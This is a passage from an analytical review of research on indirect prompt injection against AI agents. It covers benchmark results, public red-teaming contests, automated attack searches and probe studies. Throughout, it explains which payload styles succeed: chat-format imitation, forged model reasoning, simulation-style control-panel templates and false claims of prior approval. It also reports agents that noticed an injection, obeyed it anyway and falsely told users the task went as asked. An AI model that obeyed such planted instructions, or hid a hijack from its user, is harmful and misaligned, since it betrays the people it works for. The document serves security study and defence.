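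The unusual look of the text could explain part of the effect, so the researchers also gave models payloads in other models' formats. This kept the request and general style the same and changed only the payload's fit to the target. GLM-4.5's rate on InjecAgent was 0.3% or less with every other model's format. Llama 4 Maverick followed half of the plain payloads, 79% of those in its own format, and 14% to 41% of those in other models' formats. The exceptions were Qwen3 and Kimi K2, which have similar formats. Payloads made for one worked nearly as well on the other, which also points to fit as the explanation. Ye and colleagues' account, in which a model judges authority partly by how text looks, would predict this pattern.

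An attacker can look up an open model's format, so fitting a payload to it takes almost no effort. An open model's format also works to some extent against models whose own format is secret. On InjecAgent, payloads in Qwen3's format raised the success rate from 10% to 32% against GPT-4o, from 2% to 30% against Grok 3, and from 1% to 27% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AgentDojo, the same format worked well against GPT-4o and Grok 3 but hardly helped against Gemini (10%, compared with 8% for plain text). Developers can try to strip imitation tags from outside text, but imperfect imitations also beat plain payloads on the three models tested.

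The noise-like payloads in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* were just as specific to a family of models. The paper tested seven other models with GCG payloads that had worked on Qwen3-4B. Single-task payloads, which GCG had optimised for one test case each, succeeded in 61% of runs on Qwen3-4B and 22% to 25% on three much larger Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Payloads optimised for many tasks at once did somewhat better on Gemini, at 8%, and no better on the other three. A different developer's training seems to have protected models much more than larger size did.

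Attacks in ordinary language can also be specific to one model. Winning attacks from the 945 battles succeeded in 12% of replays on models they had not been written for, compared with 67% on the original target. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 72% of replays, but attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 5%. The 72% is a rough figure because only 12 attacks on GPT-5.4 were available to replay, but it would make sense for attacks that beat a strong defender to work on a weaker one as well. Neither group of attacks worked on Opus in more than 3% of replays.

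### Fitting the payload to the task

Tailoring payloads to the user's exact request did not make them more successful against Qwen3-4B. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used TAP to generate specific payloads, each written for one test case with full access to the user's request and the environment's contents, and general payloads, written to work across 18 training cases from the workspace, Slack and bank environments. The general payloads succeeded in 45.2% of runs and the specific ones in 44.6%. The general payloads also worked nearly as well in the travel environment, which was not in the training cases. CAISI's attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also carried over between environments.

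On GPT-5, the general and specific payloads also had similar average success rates, at 4.7% and 4.5%, but the general payloads worked at least once in 30% of the test cases and the specific ones in about 14%. Each case had 24 final runs. If every run had the same 4.7% chance of success, about two thirds of the cases would have had at least one success (1 − 0.953²⁴), so the chance of success again varied a lot between cases.

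On GPT-5, the general payloads worked on new combinations of tasks in the three environments that TAP had trained on, but never in the travel environment. They didn't have this limit on Qwen3-4B. So an attacker targeting the stronger model may not need to know the user's exact request, but does seem to need some idea of what kind of work the agent is doing. This is weak evidence, because there were only 20 travel cases and the success rate was under 5% to begin with.

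The wording of the successful payloads fits this interpretation. On Qwen3-4B, a generic order that claimed special authority often worked on the first try. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and carried on with the user's task. The payloads that worked on GPT-5 presented the attacker's request as normal content for that kind of document, or as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. These payloads have no tell-tale phrases for a filter to catch, and an agent can't refuse to act on all such content, because many legitimate documents also contain payment details or required steps.

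Many attacks on GPT-5 failed because it asked the user a question before acting, even when the payload included an instruction not to. That protected users in this test, where nobody answered the questions. A real user in a hurry might approve the step, particularly if it looks like part of the task.

### The attacker's skill

In all the automated tests, the results depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. The table shows how often each attacker won, with each figure based on 105 of the 945 battles.

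| Attacker | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 7% | 23% |

Testing Gemini with GPT-5.4 as the only attacker would have given a success rate of 7%, a third of what the other two attackers achieved. The choice of attacker affected the result at least as much as the choice of defender. The overall difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 as defenders (7.9% versus 9.5%) is small enough to be chance.

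The models also have different weaknesses, which the overall rates don't show. Jain and colleagues report that in the scenario with the previous user's password, attackers won 60% of battles against Opus and 7% against each of Gemini and GPT-5.4. Opus sometimes revealed the password while helping with what looked like an ordinary coding question. In another scenario, the defender had to decide whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker could write the author's reply to the reviewers. Attackers won 8 of 15 battles against Gemini there and none against Opus or GPT-5.4. Larger follow-up tests confirmed both patterns. An attacker who knows which model an agent runs on can therefore choose the kind of attack that model handles worst.

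Jain and colleagues recommend pooling attackers, because three together found about twice as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. But the three attackers also had three times as many battles, and two attacks counted as different if their wording differed at all. The pooled total is the sum of the three attackers' wins, so it doesn't show whether they found different weaknesses or exploited the same ones with different wording.

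*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* measures the effect of the attacker's skill more cleanly, by using the smaller GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write TAP's payloads and changing nothing else. For payloads written for one test case, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45% to 37%. For general payloads, it fell from 45% to 11% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. A payload that works on many tasks is apparently much harder to write, but more useful to an attacker who can't know what the user will ask.

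These rates partly reflect how often the attacking model cooperated. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an attack, or wrote a payload that warned the agent not to trust it. Even after the researchers changed the set-up to reduce this, about 23% of the final payloads they examined were empty or contained a refusal. GPT-5 refused less often. A criminal could use a model that doesn't refuse, though it might also be worse at writing attacks.

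TAP also had an inaccurate scoring model, which marked every working attack as successful but did the same for many that didn't work. Only 29% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it marked as successful actually were, so the search often settled on payloads that failed. The researchers expect that a more accurate scoring model would make the attacks considerably stronger. The success rate of just under 5% on GPT-5 is therefore better read as the result of this particular search than as a limit on what an attacker could do.

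## Competitions in which people write the attacks

Language models that write attacks sometimes refuse or keep trying nearly the same thing, which people competing for money have less reason to do. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which anyone can try to hijack an agent for a prize. Its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena ran for three weeks in late 2025. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

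CAISI helped to analyse the results. According to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, such contests are worth holding partly because leading models increasingly resist known, fixed attacks, which makes it hard to measure their security with those attacks alone.

### What competitors saw and what counted as success

Each competitor picked a scenario and a model, and Gray Swan hid the models' names. The screen showed the developer's instructions, the user's request and a tool's output with a gap for the payload. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping agent to post a five-star review, and the competitor controls the text of another customer's review that the agent reads first. After each attempt, the competitor saw the agent's response and its scores, and could revise the payload and try again.

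An attack had to pass two checks. First, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as posting a one-star review instead of a five-star one. Then a language model judged whether the agent's visible reply met the scenario's other conditions. Typically, the reply could not reveal that the agent had come across an injection, and in some scenarios it also had to give the user a false explanation. In the review scenario, the agent had to tell the user that it had posted the five-star review. The organisers added these conditions because users tend to look only at an agent's final answer, so they are likely to accept the result of a hijack if that answer shows no sign of it.

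The second check lowers attack success rates more for some models than for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second check in about 53% of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the second check in only 24% of the attempts in which it took the harmful action, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the contest's measure, but about eight times as vulnerable if only the harmful action counts.

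The lower ratio is better for comparison with AgentDojo and similar tests, which don't measure whether the agent hid anything. If an agent sends a user's money to a stranger, the user has lost it whether or not the agent hides the transfer, although a user who finds out at once has a better chance of getting it back.

### Success per attempt and per scenario

An attempt in the arena is one conversation with one payload. The 0.5% and 8.5% figures are averages over every attempt on a model, including early drafts and experiments, so they reflect typical attempts rather than the best ones.

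The results look different when measured by the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Excluding four scenarios from a pilot round, that share was 35% (13 of 37) for Opus 4.5 and 100% (all 37) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This measure is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a determined attacker could get an agent to do one particular thing.

Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, competitors would have broken it in about 80% of scenarios (1 − 0.995³²⁴). They broke it in 35%, so either some scenarios were much harder than others or competitors concentrated their attempts on a few.

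Dziemian notes that the number of successful attacks rose at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, and concludes that more effort always produced more successes. But this count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, and the roughly 60 successful attacks on Opus all came from those 13 scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, successes came faster after several thousand attempts, and the organisers suspect that competitors were reusing an approach that had worked.

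Dziemian also argues that a 0.5% rate is a serious risk for an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day. That would be true if all those texts were attacks, but most emails and web pages aren't. Attackers also seldom see the user's request, let alone the whole conversation, so the organisers call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection.

The 0.5% figure understates the risk from skilled attackers. When the organisers later replayed winning attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again, so someone who already has one of those payloads has a far better chance of success. Automated attackers can also outperform human contestants. In a replica of the arena, OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of held-out scenarios, while people succeeded in only a small share of them, according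 to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

### Did people do better than copied text?

The contest had no comparison group of published payloads, so it can't directly show how bespoke attacks compare with standard ones. Competitors got Claude Haiku 4.5 to take the harmful action in about 3% of attempts. Rashidi's fixed payloads never hijacked it, but Haiku read too few of them for the difference to mean much.

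The organisers' labels for each attempt give some indirect evidence. They used language models to sort the attackers' methods into 27 strategies, and an average attempt used about four of them. Payloads that openly ordered the agent to break its rules and payloads hidden in legitimate-looking content each succeeded 3.4% of the time, close to the overall average. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%, and emotional appeals least often, at 1.6%.

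The choice of broad strategy therefore made surprisingly little difference. The crude approach, which is also the oldest, did not do much worse than the disguised one. However, most attempts combined several strategies, so the categories overlap heavily. The 50 most active competitors also produced about 88% of the attempts, so a strategy's success rate may partly reflect which competitors favored it.

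The kind of agent mattered somewhat more. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called tools such as email, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. The coding scenarios came from transcripts of real coding sessions, and the organisers think these scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely than the simulated ones did. If so, more realistic tests would give lower rates for the other two kinds of agent too. But attackers also had different goals when targeting coding agents, which could explain the gap just as well.

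Training a model to resist injection didn't guarantee much protection against these competitors. The organisers tested SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model with such extra training, in only 29 scenarios because it can't read images. They later collected up to nine winning attacks for each model in each scenario, and found 217 out of a possible 261 against SecAlign. They found 163 against GPT-5 and 44 against Opus, even though both were tested in more scenarios.

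### Replaying the winning attacks

That collection contains 2,679 winning attacks. The organisers reran each one on all the models that could handle its scenario, including Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that hadn't been in the contest. The payloads stayed the same and still fitted the user's task, but each also ran on models that its author hadn't beaten with it, so the replays mostly measure how much of an attack's success depends on the model.

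Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, followed 53% of the attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, Gemini 3 Pro 16% and Opus 4.5 only 2.5%. Most of these rates are much higher than those in the contest because every payload in the set had already beaten at least one model. Each model's replay rate also includes the attacks that had beaten it in the contest, and these make up a large part of Opus's rate. At least half of the 44 attacks that beat Opus in the contest worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the about 67 attacks that succeeded against it in the replay.

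How often an attack worked on other models depended strongly on which model it had originally worked on. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded in 44% to 81% of replays on the other models, and those that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 12% to 69%. Attacks on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. None of the 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. Jain and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when they replayed attacks written by language models.

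According to the organisers, an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and other models share that weakness. Attacks on vulnerable models can use simpler tricks, which stronger models have learned to resist.

This may be right, but it may also be that attacks simply vary in strength and models vary in how strong an attack it takes to beat them. An attack that beats the most resistant model would then usually beat the rest, whether or not the models share a particular weakness. The replays can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require examining what happens inside the models or testing whether training one of them against the Opus attacks also protects it from other attacks.

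The two sets of attacks also come from different scenarios, which complicates the comparison. All the attacks on Opus come from the 13 scenarios in which competitors broke it, and these may have been easy for any model. The attacks on Qwen3 VL come from a much wider range. This difference could have inflated the 44% to 81% success rates of the Opus attacks on other models, but it is unlikely to explain why no Qwen3 VL attack worked on Opus. If the 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL were spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, about 97 came from the 13 in which Opus could be broken, and all of those failed against Opus.

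Because there are only 44 Opus attacks, each rate based on them is uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points either way, and by more if a few people wrote most of the attacks. The organisers ran each replay once, although the same payload often fails on a second try. Competitors chose which models to work on, but the organisers checked that the models with higher success rates hadn't simply attracted more people, so uneven effort probably doesn't explain the ranking.

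The most important limit of these results for anyone using the models today is that the organisers turned off extended reasoning ("thinking") for most of them. Kimi K2 followed 30% of the replayed attacks with thinking on and 35% with it off, but this small difference on one model doesn't show how thinking would affect the others. The contest's most successful strategy imitated a model's reasoning, and the organisers don't know whether it works as well on models that write out their reasoning. The organisers also asked developers to turn off any separate filters, so the rates are for the models alone, not the products built on them.

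### When a bespoke attack becomes a template

Some winning attacks were nearly identical. The organisers converted the winning payloads into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, linked those that were very similar, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. This left five groups with a total of 117 attacks, a small share of all the winning attacks.

The 63 attacks in the largest group all present the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, so that the agent treats the attacker's text as a command from the system. With only small changes, this template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of those scenarios and models. The group contains only successful attacks, so its size doesn't show how often the template failed.

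One competitor wrote all 63 attacks in the first group. Three other people each wrote one of the next three groups, which used techniques such as official-looking documents that claim to replace the agent's rules. Nine people contributed to the fifth group, in which the payload starts with harmless content.

The simulation template began as a bespoke attack, in that its author developed it by trying it out on these agents. By the twentieth scenario, the author was reusing it much as other people reuse the instruction to ignore earlier instructions, keeping the wrapper and changing the request. The organisers describe the template only in general terms to prevent misuse, so it isn't a standard attack for the public, though it would become one if its author posted it online unchanged.

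"Standard" and "bespoke" therefore describe an attack's history and who has access to it, not how strong it is. A new template can be as easy to reuse as the old published ones and much more effective.

### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan had already seen this in a larger contest it held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people submitted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that around 62,000 of the attacks (3.4%) made an agent break its rules. The models are now several generations old.

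The paper's own average success rate is 12.7%. The figures presumably differ because the paper divides successes by user sessions, and a competitor could send many messages in one session. By this measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. In the direct attacks, the competitor played the user, for example by asking a medical agent for another patient's records.

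Direct payloads worked better on StakeBench, probably because the agent had no reason to refuse its user's choice of product. In the 2025 contest, the developer had prohibited what the "user" wanted, so the agent had good reason to be suspicious.

The later arena, where the figure was roughly 3%, counted single attempts, required the agent's reply to meet extra conditions, and used newer models. The drop from 27.1% therefore doesn't mean that agents became nine times safer within a year.

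Reusable templates appeared in 2025 too. The paper gives success rates for one, a single-message template with a slot for the attacker's request. It worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R.

Gray Swan and its partners selected 4,700 of the winning attacks and ran them on 19 models. For most of the models, one attack per behaviour caused violations in 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten attacks per behaviour caused violations in nearly all of them. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, hadn't been in the contest, so nobody had developed any of the attacks on them. A fixed set of attacks can evidently be a severe test if people worked hard on developing them.

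How long a set of attacks remains a severe test depends partly on who sees it. After the 2025–26 arena, Gray Swan published only 95 attacks, which worked on Qwen3 VL but on no closed model. It gave the full data to the British and American government institutes, and it gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models to use in training. It kept some attacks back for future tests. Gray Swan has also repeated the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

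Gray Swan (2026) now publishes scores on an indirect-injection benchmark informed by its testing. In the December 2026 results, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable model in the arena, so a developer's ranking can change quickly. The scores don't show how much of such a change comes from experience with attacks of the same style.

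### A contest between attack programs

In the spring of 2026, about twenty teams in the AgentBeats Security Arena each built one agent to attack for them and another to defend, all using OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. The organisers, from the company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley, let the teams practise on ten public scenarios and then scored them on 21 held-back ones. Jain and colleagues used the same 21 scenarios to compare Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

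Attackers won 3,439 of the 17,584 scored battles (20%), each of which lasted up to ten rounds. Every team used the same model, so the differences between teams came from the software and instructions around it. Success rates varied by 23 percentage points between the attacking programs and by 27 between the defending ones. A model's score is therefore of limited use to a developer who doesn't know what software the model will run in.

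Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* sorts 1,433 winning attacks into ten groups by their form of argument. Four groups, containing 46% of the attacks, each include wins in several scenarios, and together they include wins in 14 of the 21 scenarios. In one form, the attacker falsely claims that the action they want was already approved. Versions of this attack with different details worked on an agent that handled expense claims and on another that reordered industrial supplies.

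Attacks are reused more loosely here than in Gray Swan's arena, where the wording hardly changed. The attacking program reuses the idea but has to write new text that suits the scenario. In one battle, a plain order to override the rules for accepting a research paper failed. The attacker won in the tenth round after it added a plausible reason and attributed the order to the review committee. The order could have come from any list of published attacks, but the added details had to suit a scientific conference.

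Lambda concludes that testing an agent one domain at a time misses attacks that work in any domain. That is a fair reading of the four groups, but each of the other six was concentrated in a single scenario, so a tester who tried only general attacks would miss them.

The final ranking is weak evidence that general methods work better for an attacker than tailored ones. One team's program identified the type of scenario and used a payload builder made for it, and it fell by at least 13 places between the public scenarios and the hidden ones. Another team's program chose from a list of general methods according to how the defender responded, and it rose by at least 13 places. This fits the automated searches on AgentDojo, where payloads written for many tasks did as well as those written for one. But these are only two teams, their programs surely differed in other ways, and the first program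 may have fallen because it was overfitted to ten known scenarios rather than because of tailoring itself.

About 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. Lambda attributes the different results to the changed wording. That may be right in some cases, but many of the attacks in Gray Swan's replays failed when rerun unchanged on the model they had originally beaten. Some of the differences were probably due to chance, which could be tested by running both versions of each pair many times.

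## Whether agents recognise, ignore or obey an injection

Agents with the same attack success rate can behave quite differently. Suppose the message from the dental practice contains the pineapple request. An agent that doesn't follow the request may find the appointment and warn the user about the request, find the appointment without mentioning the request, or give up on the task. An agent that follows the request may have written in its reasoning that it looked like an injection, or may never have considered where it came from.

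| What the agent does | Attack counts as successful | User's task gets done | User hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the user and carries on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores the payload silently | No | Yes | No |
| Abandons the task | No | No | Sometimes |
| Recognises the risk but obeys | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Obeys without considering the risk | Yes | Often | No |

Utility distinguishes an agent that gives up on the user's task from one that carries on, but neither utility nor the attack success rate measures whether the agent noticed the danger or warned the user.

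A warning remains useful after the run, because the user can block the sender or tell colleagues. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama fine-tuned to resist injection. They told each model to summarise 4,300 emails and flag anything suspicious. The emails contained injections that people had written for a public challenge. Neither model ever sent the email the attacker wanted, so the attack success rate was zero for both, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

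SecAlign's training may have taught it to answer as if the planted text weren't there. That suits a user who only wants to know about the dentist, but not one who has asked the agent to look out for attacks. Every email contained an injection, so the test can't show how much of Llama's lead came from recognising injections better and how much from a greater tendency to flag any email.

Careless scoring can count a model's warning about an injection as a successful attack. Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person company, tested 42 models in three days and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. In most of his tests, the planted text told the model to output a code word. His first scoring program counted every reply containing the word as a successful attack, including replies that quoted it while explaining that the model had refused. He found this and three other errors and rescored the saved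 replies.

### Recognising the risk and obeying anyway

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can check whether a hijacked agent had noticed the injection. Dong, Liu and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from April 2025, in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). They used the hardest attack settings from AgentDojo's banking and travel environments and selected 634 turns in which the agent had just read an injection. GPT-5.4 gave each turn one of three labels based on the agent's reasoning and next action.

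It labelled 196 turns (31%) "no deliberation", because the agent didn't consider injection, untrusted content or a conflict with the user's task in its reasoning. It labelled 298 turns (47%) "recognition but no reaction", because the agent mentioned the risk in its reasoning but didn't defend itself successfully. It labelled the remaining 140 turns (22%) "no failure", which required both an explicit decision to resist and an action that didn't help the attacker.

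In nearly half of these turns, the agent noticed that something was wrong but this didn't protect it, so better recognition alone would not have helped much.

The labels make Qwen3-8B look worse than it was, though. An agent that silently ignores a payload has not explicitly decided to resist it, so it can't get the label "no failure". GPT-5.4 gave that label to 140 turns. According to the published accuracy figures, the attack went on to fail in 92.9% of these, or 130 turns, which made up 47.8% of all turns from runs in which the attack failed. That implies about 272 turns from such runs (130 / 0.478). The other 142 had one of the two bad labels and make up 29% of the 494 turns with those labels. In those runs, the agent may have ignored the payload silently or recovered at a later step.

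These proportions may not hold for other models. Of the eight models that Dong and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B was the easiest to hijack. It carried out the attacker's task in 24% of runs in which it encountered a payload, compared with 0.4% for GLM-5.2 and, on a smaller set of tests, 1.5% for Kimi K3. The researchers didn't label the reasoning of those two much larger models, and they labelled only turns in which a detector built on the model's internal states had already picked up the payload.

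Fisher found that a larger model, the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, could recognise an injection and still obey it. The model identified the injection in its reasoning in 62 of 86 trials, but it never told the user, and it complied 39 times. According to Fisher, the model tried to guess what a grader wanted and concluded that it was supposed to comply. An odd code word is easy to recognise as part of a test, and printing it does no harm, so these trials are weak evidence of what the model would do if a stranger asked for money. In the same tests, MiniMax M3 noticed the injection in 81 of 87 trials, told the user in 32 and complied in 5.

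If an agent recognises an attack and obeys anyway, a well-timed reminder might stop it from obeying. Whenever their detector reported a payload, Dong and colleagues inserted a short passage at the start of the agent's reasoning, stating that it had just read untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. On the hardest AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Utility without an attack stayed about the same for both. A simpler reminder after every tool result cut the rates to 18.2% and 0.1% respectively, so the detector added little for the larger model.

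An agent can explicitly decide to resist an injection and still obey it. In one run, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris that opens on Sundays. The agent's reasoning began with the inserted warning, then went through the restaurants and chose one without mentioning the attacker's request again. It then sent an email to the attacker's address.

### What the internal states contain

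A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, before it replies. Dong and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the latest tool result contained a payload. They trained probes for eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and tested them on environments, attack templates and developer instructions that were all absent from the training data.

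The researchers measured the probes' success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes reached 0.93 to 0.98. They also reached about 0.95 on two of the models before those models had been trained to act as assistants. The researchers concluded that models learn to represent injections early, and that later training often fails to connect this representation to the models' behaviour.

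That conclusion depends on the probes having detected injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a detector can score nearly as well without using the model's internals. The standard test takes its negative cases from other moments in the same attacked runs, so the positive cases tend to come at particular points in the conversation, just after the agent has read a longer text. A detector using only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

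Kale and Vishwanath then built fairer comparisons for six open-weight models. They paired each attack with what they call its clean twin, the same moment in a run without the injection. They also made a harmless look-alike, which keeps the formatting but replaces the attacker's request with an innocent notice, and a version with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table gives the share of cases that the median probe flagged at its default threshold, in applications it had seen in training.

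| Test case | Should the probe flag it? | Standard training | Training with matched harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without special formatting | Yes | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% | 33% |

A stricter threshold avoids many of these false alarms. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes and the retrained probe flagged 2%.

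The standard probes had also learned something about the injections, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven conversation numbers. Retraining with matched cases raised the probes' AUROC to 0.98. Hidden states therefore contain information about the injection itself, but the original scores are poor evidence of how much. The same doubt applies to the probes on models without assistant training.

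This information may not reflect an understanding that someone is attacking. A text classifier that considers only which words appear, trained on the same matched cases, separated AgentDojo's attacks from their counterparts at least as well as the probe did. In applications it hadn't seen, the retrained probe raised few false alarms but flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting.

Another experiment by Dong and colleagues involves no training, so it avoids the problem with the training data. They put a question at the start of the model's reasoning, such as whether a tool result contained an order about how to respond, and measured how strongly the model favoured each answer. For seven of the eight models, this measure predicted the presence of a payload with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 on the best question. These scores probably overstate what an agent notices by itself, because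 the researchers picked the best of 96 questions about injection and asking a question may draw the model's attention to the payload.

For Qwen3-8B, the answers that best matched the probes concerned an order in a tool result. For the three models with the lowest attack success rates, they concerned whether injected text was influencing the model's next action. Dong and colleagues suspect that recognition protects an agent better when it is tied to the next action. That's plausible, but eight models are too few to establish it.

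### What gives an injection away

A payload's tone can matter more than its content. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested this on office assistants with long-term memory. Their attacks arrive in an email or calendar invitation, enter the agent's memory, and take effect when the user later asks for something related. They wrote the payloads for 16 scenarios in two versions, a directive one that gives the agent orders and a descriptive one that makes a polite request or states a false fact, such as a colleague's supposed new email address.

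Torres and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which they call ChatGPT, to look for prompt injection. It flagged 85% of the directive payloads and 6% of the descriptive ones, and they noticed that it tended to react to authoritative language. DataFilter, a Llama model trained to detect injections, flagged none of either kind. GPT-5.4-mini was only looking for attacks, so the 85% doesn't show how often an agent would notice them while working on a user's request.

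Torres and colleagues also tried a standard AgentDojo payload, which is worded as an order, on five memory systems. It almost always failed on three of them, worked 1% to 22% of the time on MemoryOS, depending on the underlying model, and worked 92% of the time on ExpeL. They think ExpeL obeys authoritative text because it stores records of past actions as examples for the agent to follow. Their own bespoke payloads, which are worded as descriptions, worked about 60% of the time on average but only 28% to 63% of the time on ExpeL, the least vulnerable system in that test. Ranking the five systems by the standard payload's results would therefore have been badly misleading about their vulnerability to the bespoke ones.

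Torres and colleagues didn't show that the other agents recognised the AgentDojo payload. The agents' memory systems stored it about as often as the bespoke payloads. It later took effect at most 17% of the time, mainly because the agents rarely retrieved it. When an agent didn't retrieve the payload, the test couldn't show whether it would have recognised it.

Polite wording doesn't reliably hide an injection either. In one of Fisher's tests, a support agent could issue refunds, and text in a customer's ticket told it to send $500. A calm note made to look like it came from the system worked in 24 of 48 trials, an open order to ignore the refund policy in 9, and a polite aside in 1. The agent may have recognised the order as an attack because it openly broke the rules, and may have ignored the aside because it carried too little authority.

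Models also seem less likely to obey an injection that interferes with the user's task. When a calm message asked for the code word somewhere in the answer, 16 models complied in 85 of 96 trials. When an equally calm message asked for the code word instead of an answer, they complied in 33. The first request is closer to a real attack, because most attackers have no reason to stop the agent from answering the user. But these were small, informal tests by one person, and the code word was harmless.

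### Inferring who is speaking from style

Role confusion, as described by Ye and colleagues, may explain why wording matters so much. They argue that a model infers who wrote a piece of text largely from how it sounds, and gives it that speaker's authority even when the role tags identify a different source.

To measure this, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its reply and a tool's output. They then trained probes on the hidden states to tell the five tags apart. Because the text was identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags, which avoids the kind of shortcut that Kale and Vishwanath found. The researchers then gave four open-weight models real user messages inside tool tags. The probes assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% to the user, whereas they should have identified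 the messages as tool output if the tags determined how a model represents text.

The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to upload a secret file, and planted them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Some templates simply claimed that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored the command as most like user text. The probe scores covered only the words of the command, which were the same in every template, so the surrounding text must have changed how the model represented them.

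They also tested a more tailored attack, which adds a forged passage in the style of the target model's own reasoning. In the file-upload task, a plain fake user command succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on most of the six OpenAI models, and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but rewriting the passage in a different style cut its success from 61% to 10%. The argument stayed the same, so its strength probably doesn't explain the drop.

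The case for causation is weaker for ordinary injections. A template that claims to come from the user changes how the text sounds, but the agent might also obey because it believes the claim. The probe might then register that belief without the representation affecting behaviour. Among templates that made this claim, higher probe scores still predicted more success, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. A direct test would change the hidden states without changing the text, but these experiments didn't include one. The probe results also come only from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

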